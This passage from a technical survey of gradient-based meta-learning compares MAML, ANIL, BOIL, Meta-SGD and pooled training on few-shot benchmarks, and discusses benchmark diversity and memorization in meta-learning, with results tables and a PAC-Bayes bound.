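The inner loop still affects what the body learns, because it adapts the head. Suppose a network predicts θ₂θ₁x, where θ₁ is the body and θ₂ is the head, which starts at zero. After one inner step of size α on a support example (x, y) with squared loss, the head becomes αyθ₁x. The prediction for a query input x′ is then αyθ₁²xx′. θ₁ is squared because it computes the features of both the query input and the support input from which the head learned. The outer loop therefore favours features from which a head can learn quickly. Collins and colleagues proved that this kind of pressure recovers the true features in linear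 problems.

Raghu and colleagues compared MAML and ANIL on image classification and on three simulated control problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for image classification and the total reward for control, where higher is better even when the numbers are negative. The last column gives results for a variant without a head, which they tested only on images.

| Benchmark | MAML | ANIL | No head at test time |
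|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, one example | 93.7 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, five examples | 96.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, one example | 46.9 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, five examples | 63.1 | 61.5 | 62.2 |
| HalfCheetah-Direction | 170.4 | 363.2 | |
| HalfCheetah-Velocity | −139.0 | −120.9 | |
| 2D-Navigation | −20.3 | −20.1 | |

On MiniImageNet, ANIL scores 1.6 points lower than MAML with five examples and about the same with one. It scores higher than MAML on Omniglot. ANIL is also faster because it does not compute or differentiate through updates to the body. On average, it ran 1.7 times as fast as MAML in training and 4.1 times as fast at test time. First-order MAML matches ANIL's training speed but is slower at test time because it still adapts every layer to each new environment.

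The largest gap in the table, on HalfCheetah-Direction, is weak evidence about transfer because the test has no held-out environment. The problem's two environments reward HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for running forwards and backwards respectively, and the agent trains on both. The scores also come from three training runs per method, and Raghu and colleagues' MAML results did not match those in the original MAML paper, which they say may be due to large variation between random starts. ANIL's reward of 363.2 does show that a fixed body with an adaptable last layer can produce opposite behaviours.

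### Classifying without a head

Raghu and colleagues then removed the head at test time, in a variant called NIL (No Inner Loop). The network, trained with ANIL, passes each support image through its body and stores the resulting features. It then computes the cosine similarity between a query image's features and those of each support image, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. These similarities weight the support labels, and the query gets the label with the largest total weight. None of the network's weights change during this process. The order of the labels doesn't matter, because each label is supplied with its support image.

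This variant scored as well as ANIL on all four image benchmarks, so the features alone account for nearly all the test accuracy. But a head that adapts by gradient descent depends on its starting weights. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (*Understanding Transfer Learning and Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Techniques*, 2023) replaced the learned starting head of a first-order MAML network with a random one before adaptation. Accuracy fell, and extra inner steps did not restore it. The outer loop evidently tunes the head to learn from very little data, even though comparing features directly can work as well. They also found that MAML's accuracy with one example per class fell when its training environments offered more examples per class, so the shared part is partly fitted to the number of examples it was trained with.

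Whether training needs a head is less clear. Raghu and colleagues trained networks in several ways and tested them all without a head. With five examples per class, the features from MAML and ANIL reached 61.5 and 62.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.4 per cent for ordinary classification training. Training without a head gave 43.0 per cent, no better than random features (43.2 per cent). Training one shared head on all environments, with no inner loop, gave 34.2 per cent, which is unsurprising because the head receives contradictory targets when labels are swapped between environments.

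Raghu and colleagues conclude from these scores that a head specific to each environment is important during training. Their headless training does poorly, but other headless methods do not. The prototypical network, in both training and testing, averages the support features of each class and assigns a query image to the nearest average. Hu and colleagues list scores of 68 per cent or more for this method with five examples, on both MiniImageNet and a similar benchmark of small images, using a four-layer network with twice as many filters. Training may therefore need only some way for each environment to define its own classes, such as an adapted head or class averages.

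Raghu and colleagues extend their argument to networks that adapt through their input. Such a network can encode the whole support set together, so that each image's features depend on the others, or encode each image separately, which is pure feature reuse. They cite an early system that reached 44.2 per cent on MiniImageNet with one example when it encoded the images together and 41.2 per cent when it encoded them separately. They call this difference small, but it is five times the 0.6 points that MAML lost through freezing with one example. A later comparison they cite found a gap of about one point between the two kinds of system.

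### Learning rates below zero

MAML uses one inner learning rate for all weights. A variant called Meta-SGD gives every weight its own rate, and the outer loop learns these rates along with the starting weights. The rates can be negative, in which case the inner loop moves a weight in the direction that increases the support loss.

Starshak (2022) trained one four-layer network with Meta-SGD and one with MAML, on MiniImageNet with one example per class, in *Negative Inner-Loop Learning Rates Learn Universal Features*. The learning rates that Meta-SGD learned were negative on average in all four body layers, from −0.004 in the second to −0.018 in the fourth, and averaged 0.043 in the head. The rates within each body layer varied by more than the size of their mean, so many individual weights still had positive rates.

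Starshak hypothesizes that negative rates push the body away from features specific to the current environment and towards universal ones. To test this, Starshak removed the heads and measured how well the features classified images before adaptation, after adaptation to the same environment, and after adaptation to a different one. Adapting to a different environment raised the Meta-SGD network's accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered the MAML network's by 0.3. In the results, both networks became slightly worse on the environment they had just adapted to, although the abstract reports an improvement for MAML.

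The hypothesis needs stronger evidence than this. The p-value of 0.00044 comes from comparing repeated evaluations of two networks, so it cannot show whether another training run would give the same result. In Raghu and colleagues' experiments, accuracies on MiniImageNet varied between runs by about as much as the whole effect. Consistent with the freezing test, adaptation did not measurably improve the body features of either network.

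*Meta-learning with negative learning rates* (Bernacchia, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for negative rates in a simpler setting, one-step MAML on linear regression with separate inner learning rates for training and testing. When the model has more parameters than there are query examples across all training environments, the best training rate is always negative and the best test rate is always positive.

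A negative inner learning rate helps because it makes the learned starting point less sensitive to noise in the query targets. It increases the distance to an environment's optimum before the outer loop measures the query error, while the noise stays the same size. The inner step also adds noise from the support set, which limits how far below zero the rate should go. Positive inner steps had the opposite effect with environments A and B, where they flattened MAML's objective and made its minimum easier for noise to move.

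Using the best training rate can lower the test loss only modestly. In Bernacchia's example with 60 parameters, three training environments and two query examples in each, the formula gives an expected test loss of 0.72 with a training rate of 0.2, 0.70 with no inner loop in training, and 0.68 at the best rate, which is about −1. With very many environments the training rate stops mattering, because the outer loop has enough data to average the noise away. A small neural network trained on three environments also did best with a slightly negative rate, −0.0075.

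Bernacchia's result does not explain Starshak's, because it concerns a single learning rate used only in training. Meta-SGD also uses its learned rates at test time, and those rates have different signs in the body and the head.

Accuracy also does not seem to depend on the negative learning rates. *Learning where to learn* (von Oswald, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) trained a version of Meta-SGD that replaces every negative rate with zero. This version scored 50.4 per cent with one example and 64.8 per cent with five, while the published scores for ordinary Meta-SGD are 50.5 and 64.0 per cent. More than 70 per cent of the modified version's rates ended at zero. The benefit of learning the rates may come simply from stopping some weights from changing.

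Von Oswald and colleagues' main method learns an on-off switch for each weight. The outer loop tends to switch a weight off when the change that reduces the support loss would increase the query loss. About three quarters of the weights were frozen, with the highest share in the early layers and the lowest in the later ones, which broadly agrees with Raghu and colleagues. But the method classified 67.0 per cent of images correctly with five examples, against 63.2 per cent for MAML and 61.5 for ANIL. Some adaptation in the body therefore helps, provided the outer loop learns which weights to adapt.

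### Larger networks and unfamiliar datasets

Von Oswald and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-12, a deeper and wider network. With one example per class, MAML scored 53.9 per cent and ANIL 55.3. With five, MAML scored 69.4 and ANIL 70.0. Adapting the body had given a small advantage in the four-layer network but gave none here, so the finding that the body can stay fixed is not limited to very small networks. The version with learned non-negative rates again beat both, scoring 56.4 per cent with one example and 73.0 with five.

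They also trained four-layer networks on MiniImageNet and tested them on other datasets, which is a better test of whether the features are generic. With five examples per class, MAML reached 53.1 per cent accuracy on photographs of bird species and 44.6 per cent on photographs of cars. ANIL reached 55.8 and 46.6, and the best version with learned switches reached 62.0 and 53.2. Telling similar cars apart is a hard task as well as an unfamiliar one, so the low scores alone do not show that the features are poor. But changing the network selectively gained six or seven points over adapting only the head, far more than adapting the body in the inner loop gained on MiniImageNet.

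Hu and colleagues' experiments show the effect of unfamiliar data more clearly. They used a vision transformer, a much larger type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They first trained it on ImageNet without labels, then meta-trained it as a prototypical network on eight image datasets. At test time they either froze the body or adjusted all of it with a few gradient steps on the support set.

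Adjusting the body helped most on the two datasets absent from meta-training, one of traffic signs and one of everyday scenes, where it raised average accuracy from 55.7 per cent with a frozen body to 75.7. Over all ten datasets, including held-out classes from the eight used in meta-training, it raised the average from 78.4 to 83.1. These gains required a learning rate chosen separately for each dataset, using five extra labelled environments. With a single rate of 0.01, adjustment still raised accuracy on the two unfamiliar datasets to 73.3 per cent, but it lowered the average over all ten to 76.1 because accuracy fell on the familiar ones.

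The same network classified 98 per cent of MiniImageNet queries correctly with a frozen body and five examples. This score is not comparable with Raghu and colleagues' 61 per cent because MiniImageNet's test classes come from ImageNet, so the pretraining data probably included images of them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap conflicts with the usual definition of few-shot learning.

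Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, used no outer loop. They adapted the image encoder of CLIP, a network pretrained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to small environments from ten datasets, with at most ten examples per class. Average accuracy was 77.2 per cent when they trained only a new head and 81.0 per cent when they adjusted every layer.

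Luo and colleagues also found that full adjustment changed the weights very little in each of the twelve blocks. Yet CKA fell substantially in the deepest layers while staying high in the first layers. Raghu and colleagues had cited small weight changes in MAML's body as supporting evidence for feature reuse, but that inference would fail in a large pretrained network.

The benefit of adjusting the whole network also varied widely between datasets. It was 0.4 points on photographs of flowers, where a new head alone reached 95.5 per cent, but 8.1 points on line drawings and 8.4 on diseased plant leaves.

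## Tasks that force the features to change

Raghu and colleagues found feature reuse on benchmarks whose held-out classes resemble the training classes, so the reuse may be due to the benchmarks rather than to MAML. To test this, some researchers built environments in which the features should change, and others altered the algorithm so that only the features could change.

### Functions drawn from random networks

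In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Brando Miranda, Yu-Xiong Wang and Sanmi Koyejo generated regression environments from small neural networks with random weights. Each environment is the function one network computes on inputs between −1 and 1, and the learner has to reproduce it from a few sampled points. They drew the body's weights with one spread and the head's with another. They intended the body's spread to be larger, so that the functions would differ mainly in their features and a learner would gain little by adapting its head.

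Such functions are hard for a learner that adapts only its head. Suppose each unit in the body computes max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of x = −b/w and sloped on the other. The body's weights w and b determine where this bend lies, and the head can only scale and add the units' outputs. If the body has bends only at −0.5 and 0.5, no head can produce a function that bends at 0.2, so the inner loop has to move a bend. A body with hundreds of closely spaced bends could approximate the function without moving any, but its head would have hundreds of weights to fit from the support set.

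The three researchers measured feature change as one minus the CCA score between the body's activations before and after adaptation. In Raghu and colleagues' MiniImageNet experiments, the change was about 0.10 ± 0.02, so the three researchers set their threshold at 0.12. After a single inner step, MAML's features changed by more than 0.12 in all of the more than sixteen families of functions. In one family with 200 training functions, the average change was 0.36.

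MAML therefore changes its features substantially in some environments, even though the algorithm is the same. It is less clear that the environments required this change. The 0.36 comes from a family in which the body's and the head's weights had the same spread, so the large change did not depend on the special design. Comparing it with 0.12 also means comparing a fully connected network doing regression with a convolutional network classifying photographs. Without a freezing test, nobody can tell whether the learner would have done worse with a fixed body. Raising the number of inner steps from 1 to 32 had little effect on the features or the error.

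Large feature changes also did not guarantee transfer. With 200 training functions, the loss on those functions kept falling while the loss on held-out functions rose. This happened in more than 30 experiments, and the features of these overfitted networks still moved by more than 0.12. With unlimited training functions, both losses fell and the features moved by 0.44. But the functions in that run were sine waves instead of random networks, so the improvement could come from the simpler functions as well as from their larger number.

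### Adapting the body and freezing the head

Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020) forced the features to change through the algorithm. The inner loop of their method, BOIL (Body Only update in Inner Loop), changes the body and leaves the head fixed, which is the reverse of ANIL. The outer loop trains every layer.

The head holds one vector v_c for each class c, and the network scores a class by the product of v_c with the image's features f. Let p_c be the probability that the network gives class c. For a support image of class y, the gradients of the usual classification loss are

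with respect to f: Σ_c p_c v_c − v_y

with respect to v_y: −(1 − p_y) f

ANIL follows the second gradient, which moves the vector for class y towards the features of its support images. BOIL changes the body along the first gradient, which moves the features towards v_y and away from the average of all the class vectors. Because the labels are shuffled between environments, the body cannot learn in advance which vector belongs to which class, so one inner step has to move the features of five classes towards five different vectors.

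Oh and colleagues tested whether the features changed by classifying images without the head, much as Raghu and colleagues had done. On MiniImageNet with five examples per class, accuracy with BOIL's features rose from 32.0 per cent before adaptation to 64.6 per cent after it, while accuracy with MAML's features barely changed, from 64.6 to 64.5 per cent. Nearly all of the change in BOIL's features took place in the last of the four body layers, so its shared part combines reusable low-level features with a final layer that is a good starting point for learning.

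The next table gives the percentage of correct answers after one inner step with five examples per class. The network has four body layers with 64 filters each. The bird dataset contains photographs of different species, and the car dataset contains photographs of different models.

| Trained on | Tested on | MAML | ANIL | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniImageNet | MiniImageNet | 61.8 | 63.0 | 66.5 |
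| Birds | Birds | 69.7 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Cars | Cars | 53.2 | 62.0 | 75.2 |
| MiniImageNet | Birds | 53.1 | 55.8 | 60.9 |
| MiniImageNet | Cars | 44.6 | 46.6 | 50.6 |
| Birds | Cars | 41.2 | 43.1 | 47.3 |
| Cars | Birds | 32.2 | 38.0 | 45.9 |
| Cars | MiniImageNet | 30.6 | 35.4 | 44.5 |

BOIL beats ANIL by three to five points when the training images are general photographs or birds, and by eight to thirteen when they are cars. A network trained only on cars has the least varied features, so changing them helps it most.

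Part of BOIL's advantage comes from ANIL's weak head. In the headless test on MiniImageNet, ANIL's features scored 66.1 per cent without any adaptation, against 66.5 for BOIL. When networks trained on MiniImageNet were tested on cars, the headless scores were 49.6 for ANIL and 50.6 for BOIL. BOIL's lead thus shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.3 on MiniImageNet and from 4.1 to 1.0 on cars. The headless comparison covers only networks trained on MiniImageNet, so it does not explain the larger gains after training on cars.

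Oh and colleagues also acknowledge that their settings favour BOIL over MAML and ANIL, but they report that BOIL still performs best when each method uses its own best settings. The results were very sensitive to the head's inner learning rate, and small nonzero rates did far worse than either freezing the head or using the body's rate of 0.5. On MiniImageNet, accuracy was 66.5 per cent at a rate of zero, 38.8 at 0.05, 49.5 at 0.1 and 61.8 at 0.5.

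BOIL also beat MAML on the larger ResNet-12, scoring 70.5 per cent on MiniImageNet with five examples, against MAML's 68.5. Oh and colleagues then removed the last skip connection, a shortcut that carries a layer's input past it and strong gradients back to earlier layers. This confined most of the change to the last block and raised BOIL's score to 71.3. When the networks were trained on cars and tested on MiniImageNet, the two BOIL versions scored 45.9 and 48.4, against 34.4 for ordinary MAML.

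### Training on all classes at once

MiniImageNet also allows training without an inner loop. The experimenter trains one network to classify images into all 64 training classes, then discards the 64-output head, freezes the body and fits a new head to the support set of each held-out environment. This pooled training works because an image belongs to the same class in every environment. A network that can tell all 64 classes apart has solved all 7.6 million five-class training environments, since each uses only five of the 64 outputs.

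In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) reimplemented several methods under common conditions. On MiniImageNet, with a four-layer network, pooled training and MAML scored almost the same with five examples per class (62.5 and 62.7 per cent), but MAML led by 46.5 to 42.1 with one. Pooled training outperformed MAML in both cases when given a head that compares only the directions of feature vectors and ignores their lengths, scoring 48.2 per cent with one example and 66.4 with five.

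The difference was larger on unfamiliar images. Chen and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on MiniImageNet and tested it on bird species with five examples of each. Pooled training scored 65.6 per cent, a prototypical network 62.0 and MAML 51.3. But MAML took only a few gradient steps on each support set, while the new head for pooled training took 100. With 100 steps, MAML became considerably more accurate, most of all on the birds. So some of its deficit came from taking too few steps rather than from its features.

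*Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) obtained stronger results by fitting the new head with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. With ResNet-12, pooled training scored 62.0 per cent with one example and 79.6 with five. MetaOptNet, the best competing method with an inner loop, scored 62.6 and 78.6. BOIL's best ResNet-12 score with five examples was 71.3, from a slightly narrower network.

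Tian and colleagues also trained on ImageNet classes alone and tested on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets that includes handwritten characters, fungi and traffic signs. Pooled training averaged 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 60.9 per cent for the best of seven earlier methods, chosen separately for each dataset. It was less accurate than the best earlier method only on Aircraft.

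Tian and colleagues trained a larger network on the pooled MiniImageNet images without class labels, and it reached 73.9 per cent accuracy with five examples, against 73.8 for the same kind of network trained with labels. A procedure that contains no environments can evidently produce good features for these benchmarks.

These results seem to contradict Raghu and colleagues' finding that multitask training did worse than random features, but their multitask network had a single shared head, whose targets conflicted between environments. Pooled training avoids this conflict by giving each class its own output. In the same experiment, it scored 39.7 per cent with one example, against 32.9 for random features. Its features also resembled MAML's, with a CCA score of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for the multitask network and 0.51 between two separately trained MAML networks.

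Giving each environment its own head also removes the conflict. Tian and colleagues tried this with one shared body and scored 58.5 per cent with one example, 3.5 points below pooled training. They conclude that much of pooled training's strength comes from merging the environments into a single, harder problem, where the network has to separate every class from all the others.

### Why the comparisons disagree

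Published comparisons conflict even for genuine pooled training. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the same network and optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates) for pooled training and MAML, and trained both until their losses levelled off. The table below compares their results with the other published ones, for small convolutional networks on MiniImageNet with five examples per class.

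| Comparison | Pooled training | MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Raghu and colleagues | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Chen and colleagues, pooled training without augmentation | 54.5 | |
| Miranda and colleagues | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, with augmentation | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Tian and colleagues | 71.6 | 63.1 |

MAML's score varies by no more than a point between groups, while the score for pooled training varies by 17 points. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from how well each group trained the pooled model.

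In Chen and colleagues' experiments, data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recolouring the images) added eight points. Without it, their pooled network overfitted the 64 training classes. Their score without augmentation was almost the same as that of Raghu and colleagues. This suggests, but does not prove, that a lack of augmentation also held back pooled training in Raghu and colleagues' experiments.

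How the new head is fitted matters about as much. On one set of ResNet-12 features, Tian and colleagues scored 70.0 per cent by giving each query the label of its nearest support image and 78.3 per cent with logistic regression. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length and adding altered copies of the support images raised the logistic regression score to 79.6 per cent.

Tian and colleagues also used 64 filters in each layer of their small network, twice as many as Miranda and colleagues used on MiniImageNet. Width alone probably does not explain MAML's lower score, since Oh and colleagues' MAML network also had 64 filters and scored only 61.8.

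The optimizers also differed. Tian and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent and cut the learning rate in stages. Miranda and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, because MAML often becomes unstable without it. They conjectured that this would hurt pooled training only a little. But identical settings can still favour one method, and pooled training may have had more to gain from its own settings. Tian and colleagues' comparison has the opposite weakness, because they tuned their own method carefully but took MAML's score from the original 2017 experiments, which used half as many filters.

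### Measuring the diversity of a benchmark

Miranda and colleagues proposed that pooled training and MAML do equally well when environments differ little from one another, and devised a diversity coefficient to measure this. They take a fixed network, called the probe, and fit a new head to the labelled images of one environment. For each weight w_k of the probe, they then compute

F_k = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂w_k)²,

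where p(y|x) is the probability that the probe gives label y for image x, and the average runs over images and over labels drawn from the probe's own predictions. F_k is large if a small change in that weight would alter the predictions a great deal. The list of all these numbers serves as a fingerprint of the environment. The distance between two environments is one minus the cosine similarity of their fingerprints, and the diversity coefficient is the average distance over many pairs. It lies between 0 and 1.

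With four probes, MiniImageNet scored between 0.06 and 0.12. CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark of small images, scored between 0.06 and 0.10. About two thirds of random pairs of five-class environments drawn from 64 classes have no class in common, so shared classes do not explain these low values.

On both benchmarks, MAML and pooled training scored about the same with a small network and with ResNet-12, except in one case where pooled training was worse. On MiniImageNet, widening the small network from 4 to 32 filters did not change this result. The two methods reached similar accuracy with quite different features. Their body activations were much further apart than MAML's were before and after adaptation.

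Miranda and colleagues used synthetic data to study higher diversity. Each class was a bell curve on the number line. The learner saw ten examples from each of five curves, then had to decide which curve had produced a new number. Spreading the centres of the curves further apart raised the diversity coefficient from 0.25 to 0.55. MAML and pooled training scored alike when diversity was low, but pooled training did better as diversity rose. Miranda and colleagues had hoped that diverse environments would favour MAML. Widely spaced curves are also easier to tell apart, so the experiment changed the difficulty along with the diversity. It also did not make the features of one environment unsuitable for the next.

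On real images, the difference was small and in the opposite direction. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) compared the methods on many datasets and measured each gap in standard deviations. On average, MAML led by 0.105 on the high-diversity datasets, and pooled training led by 0.091 on the low-diversity ones. Among the high-diversity comparisons where the difference passed a statistical test, MAML won 18 and pooled training won 6. MAML's average lead of about a tenth of a standard deviation is small for a method that the paper also describes as harder to train.

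The coefficient is hard to interpret. The class centres nearly coincide in the least diverse synthetic benchmark, yet it scores 0.25, at least twice as high as MiniImageNet, because its probe is a different network. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (Miranda, Wang and Koyejo, 2021) used an earlier version of the measure, which directly compared a probe's activations on the images of two environments. It gave MiniImageNet a diversity of zero to six decimal places, even with an untrained probe. Since the environments contain different photographs, this result probably reflects the measure more than the benchmark.

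A high average distance between environments also does not guarantee the formal diversity condition for linear problems. If environments are split evenly between two of three necessary directions, they are far apart on average but contain no information about the third.

### What an inner loop adds to good features

An inner loop can help during training, at test time or both. On MiniImageNet, pooled training followed by a well-fitted head does at least as well as most methods that use an inner loop during training. Adapting more than the head at test time can lower accuracy when support data are scarce. Tian and colleagues cite an earlier method that adjusted a whole pretrained network on one example per class and scored 57.7 per cent, while their frozen version of the same architecture scored 61.1 per cent.

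Adapting the body becomes worthwhile with more support data and less familiar environments. *Benchmarking for Practice* (2025) classified crops in Estonian fields from time series, after training on fields in Latvia or in Latvia and Portugal. With 20 examples per class, adjusting the whole network beat adjusting only the head in every case. Although ANIL trains for head-only adaptation, it did no better than the other methods when only the head was adjusted.

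Recent systems that use large pretrained networks tend to put the environment-specific part on top of the pretrained features. *EfficientFSL* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tunes a very small number of parameters for each problem and takes the rest from a pretrained vision transformer. It reports competitive accuracy with much less memory and training time than adjusting the whole network. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) uses an image network pretrained on ImageNet to turn each picture into features. An outer loop then trains a transformer to classify a query by reading it together with the labelled support features. The environments come from Meta-Album, a collection of 30 datasets in ten domains. The outer loop learns how to use the features, but the features themselves come from ordinary training.

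The case for an inner loop during training is stronger when the environments cannot be merged into one problem. Every photograph in MiniImageNet has one correct class, but in the family of 200 random functions the input 0.3 has up to 200 correct outputs, and a single pooled output could only learn their average. Giving each function its own head removes the conflict, but a new head will fit a new function only if the body already computes the features that function needs. Otherwise the learner has to change the body using only a few points, and training with an inner loop can prepare the body for such changes. Tian and colleagues qualify their own conclusion in a similar way, since they expect that MAML may still be the better choice outside image classification, for instance in reinforcement learning.

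## Predicting the pose of objects from fifty training objects

On MiniImageNet, pooled training succeeds because an image has the same class in every environment. The same consistency makes memorization possible in a system with an inner loop. *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, by Mingzhang Yin and four colleagues, examines this fault in the task of predicting how far an object has turned, where it is easy to see.

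Yin and colleagues rendered 100 grey pictures of each of 65 objects, placed at random orientations on a table. The objects come from ten categories, such as aeroplanes, sofas and television monitors. The target is the object's angle from a reference orientation, on a scale from 0 to 10, and every object has its own reference. Each object is one environment, with 15 support pictures and 15 query pictures. They trained on 50 randomly chosen objects and tested on the other 15.

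A picture of an unfamiliar chair shows which way the chair faces, but only the labelled support pictures show which direction counts as zero. For the fifty training objects, however, a network can memorize every reference orientation, recognize the object in the query picture and compute the angle without the support set. Memorizing fails on new objects but works on new pictures of the training objects, so it differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of individual examples.

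### What counts as memorization

Yin and colleagues define complete memorization as

I(ŷ*; D | x*, θ) = 0.

Here x* is the query picture, ŷ* the prediction, D the support set and θ the weights of the shared part. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, once the query picture and the shared weights are known, the support set gives no further information about the prediction.

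Memorization does harm only if the true answer y* depends on the support set D. Suppose a new chair's reference orientation is equally likely to be any of eight directions, and the support pictures determine which one. The support set then provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits about the answer, so I(y*; D | x*) = 3, and a memorizing network uses none of them. For a training chair, the query picture identifies the chair and therefore its reference orientation, so the support set adds no information. The outer loop uses only training chairs, so the query loss doesn't reward a network for using the support set.

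Memorization is possible here because each object looks different, so one function can fit all the training environments, which means they are not mutually exclusive. Yin and colleagues expect the same problem in a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is an environment and the patient's medical history is the support set. A network could learn to recognize the training patients from their symptoms, ignore their histories, and then do badly with new patients.

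### Errors on new objects

Yin and colleagues tested MAML and a conditional neural process, a network that adapts without gradient steps. This network encodes each support picture with its label, combines the results into a summary of 200 numbers, and predicts the query angle from the summary and the query picture.

On the 15 new objects, MAML's mean squared error was 5.39, and a regularizer designed to prevent memorization reduced it to 2.26. The conditional neural process had an error of 8.48, or 2.89 with the regularizer. If the angles are spread evenly from 0 to 10, always answering 5 gives an error of about 8.3, so the unregularized neural process did no better than a constant guess. MAML kept some ability to adapt because gradient descent still changes its weights at test time, whereas the neural process had never learned to use its summary of the examples.

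Even the regularized systems were inaccurate. An error of 2.26 means that predictions were typically off by 1.5 units, or 54 degrees if the scale covers a full turn.

A simpler test shows the same fault. Each environment is a sine wave with one of twenty amplitudes between 0.1 and 4, and the learner has to predict the wave's height at a given position. Both systems solve this easily. Yin and colleagues then added the amplitude to the input, encoded as twenty numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The test waves could have any amplitude in the range, and their codes were random.

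The regularizer reduced the neural process's errors in two versions of the test from 0.91 to 0.11 and from 0.92 to 0.09. It also reduced MAML's errors, from 0.46 to 0.16 and from 0.13 to 0.06. It pushed the weights attached to the amplitude code close to zero, so the network had to infer the amplitude from the support set.

### Accuracy before adaptation

Few-shot classification usually avoids memorization because each environment assigns its labels at random. Yin and colleagues removed this randomness from Omniglot by giving each of 1,200 training characters a permanent label from 1 to 20, with 60 characters per label. They built every environment by choosing one character per label. This yields about 4 × 10³⁵ possible environments, but a single function from characters to labels solves them all, so a large number of environments does not by itself prevent memorization.

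The table shows MAML's accuracy in per cent, with and without the regularizer. The scores before adaptation were measured on training environments, and the held-out scores were measured after adaptation. Random guessing would score 5 per cent on Omniglot and 20 per cent on MiniImageNet.

| Fixed-label benchmark | MAML before adaptation | MAML held-out | Regularized before adaptation | Regularized held-out |
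|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, one example | 99.2 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 83.3 |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, five examples | 45.1 | 50.7 | 5.0 | 94.1 |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, one example | 99.4 | 26.3 | 20.0 | 43.6 |
| MiniImageNet, 5 classes, five examples | 21.0 | 41.6 | 20.2 | 53.8 |

Both versions score close to 100 per cent on the training environments after adaptation, so the usual training score does not distinguish them, but the score before adaptation does. One version already scores 99.2 per cent before adaptation. Good general features could not produce this score, because the labels are arbitrary and a character's shape does not predict its number. The shared part must have stored the labels, and the support set added at most 0.8 points.

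With five examples per class on Omniglot, the score before adaptation had a standard deviation of 39 points across runs, so some runs evidently memorized and others did not. Pose prediction also had two distinct outcomes. The runs that memorized reached a lower training error than those that used the support set, so choosing the run with the best training score would select one that memorized.

The regularizer restores adaptation, but the features learned with it are not necessarily strong. On MiniImageNet, a nearest-neighbour baseline scored 41.1 per cent with one example and 51.0 per cent with five, within three points of regularized MAML.

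### Why weight decay does not cure it

Weight decay, the standard remedy for overfitting, penalizes the squares of all the weights. It lowered the neural process's pose error only from 8.48 to 6.86. Another standard method, which adds learned noise to every weight, gave an error of 7.73.

Both methods treat all weights alike, so they make it harder to store reference orientations but also restrict the weights that have to respond to the support set. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about gradient-based systems, in which weight decay limits how flexibly the inner loop can adapt.

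Weight decay can even increase the error. Janarthanan Rajendran, Alex Irpan and Eric Jang found in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* that the MAML baseline in the pose experiment had a weight decay penalty. Removing it lowered the error from 5.39 to 3.74, so part of MAML's poor result came from too much regularization.

### A penalty on the shared weights

Yin and colleagues' regularizer penalizes only the weights that the inner loop does not adapt to the support set. In MAML, these are the early layers that encode the image.

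The method replaces each penalized weight with a bell curve that has a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and draws a fresh value from it whenever the network runs. The outer loop then minimizes

average query loss + β · KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learned curves lie from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one weight it equals

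½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A weight with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, but it is pure noise and cannot store anything. A weight with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is precise enough to be useful and has a penalty of 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits. The sum of the penalties over all weights is an upper limit on the information the weights hold about the answers in the training environments.

This penalizes memorization. Storing one of eight reference directions takes three bits per object, or 150 bits for fifty objects, in addition to whatever the network needs to recognize each object. A procedure for reading the reference from the support set needs no more storage for five thousand objects than for fifty. The network still memorizes if β is too small, and its weights cannot hold enough information for the task if β is too large.

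Yin and colleagues also tried penalizing the information in the encoded query picture instead of the weights. This sometimes failed, depending on the learning rate. They suspect that the network computed the angle early and passed on only that number, which takes few bits. Penalizing the weights prevents this, because the weights must store a lot of information to compute the angle, even though the angle itself takes few bits.

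The method needs some weights that the inner loop does not adapt. If the inner loop adapts every layer, as in the original MAML, the designer first has to exclude some layers from adaptation. The strength β also has to be tuned on extra environments, which may be scarce.

### A bound on the error in new environments

Yin and colleagues support the penalty with a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds of this type limit a learner's error with high probability, and they are looser the further its distribution over weights has moved from one fixed before training. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

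error in new environments ≤ training error + (√(1/(2(K−1))) + √(1/(2(n−1)))) · √(KL + ln(n(K+1)/δ)).

Here n is the number of training environments and K the number of query examples in each. The proof applies a standard bound twice, once to go from the n training environments to all environments and once to go from the K query examples to all examples within an environment. It assumes that training and test environments come independently from the same distribution.

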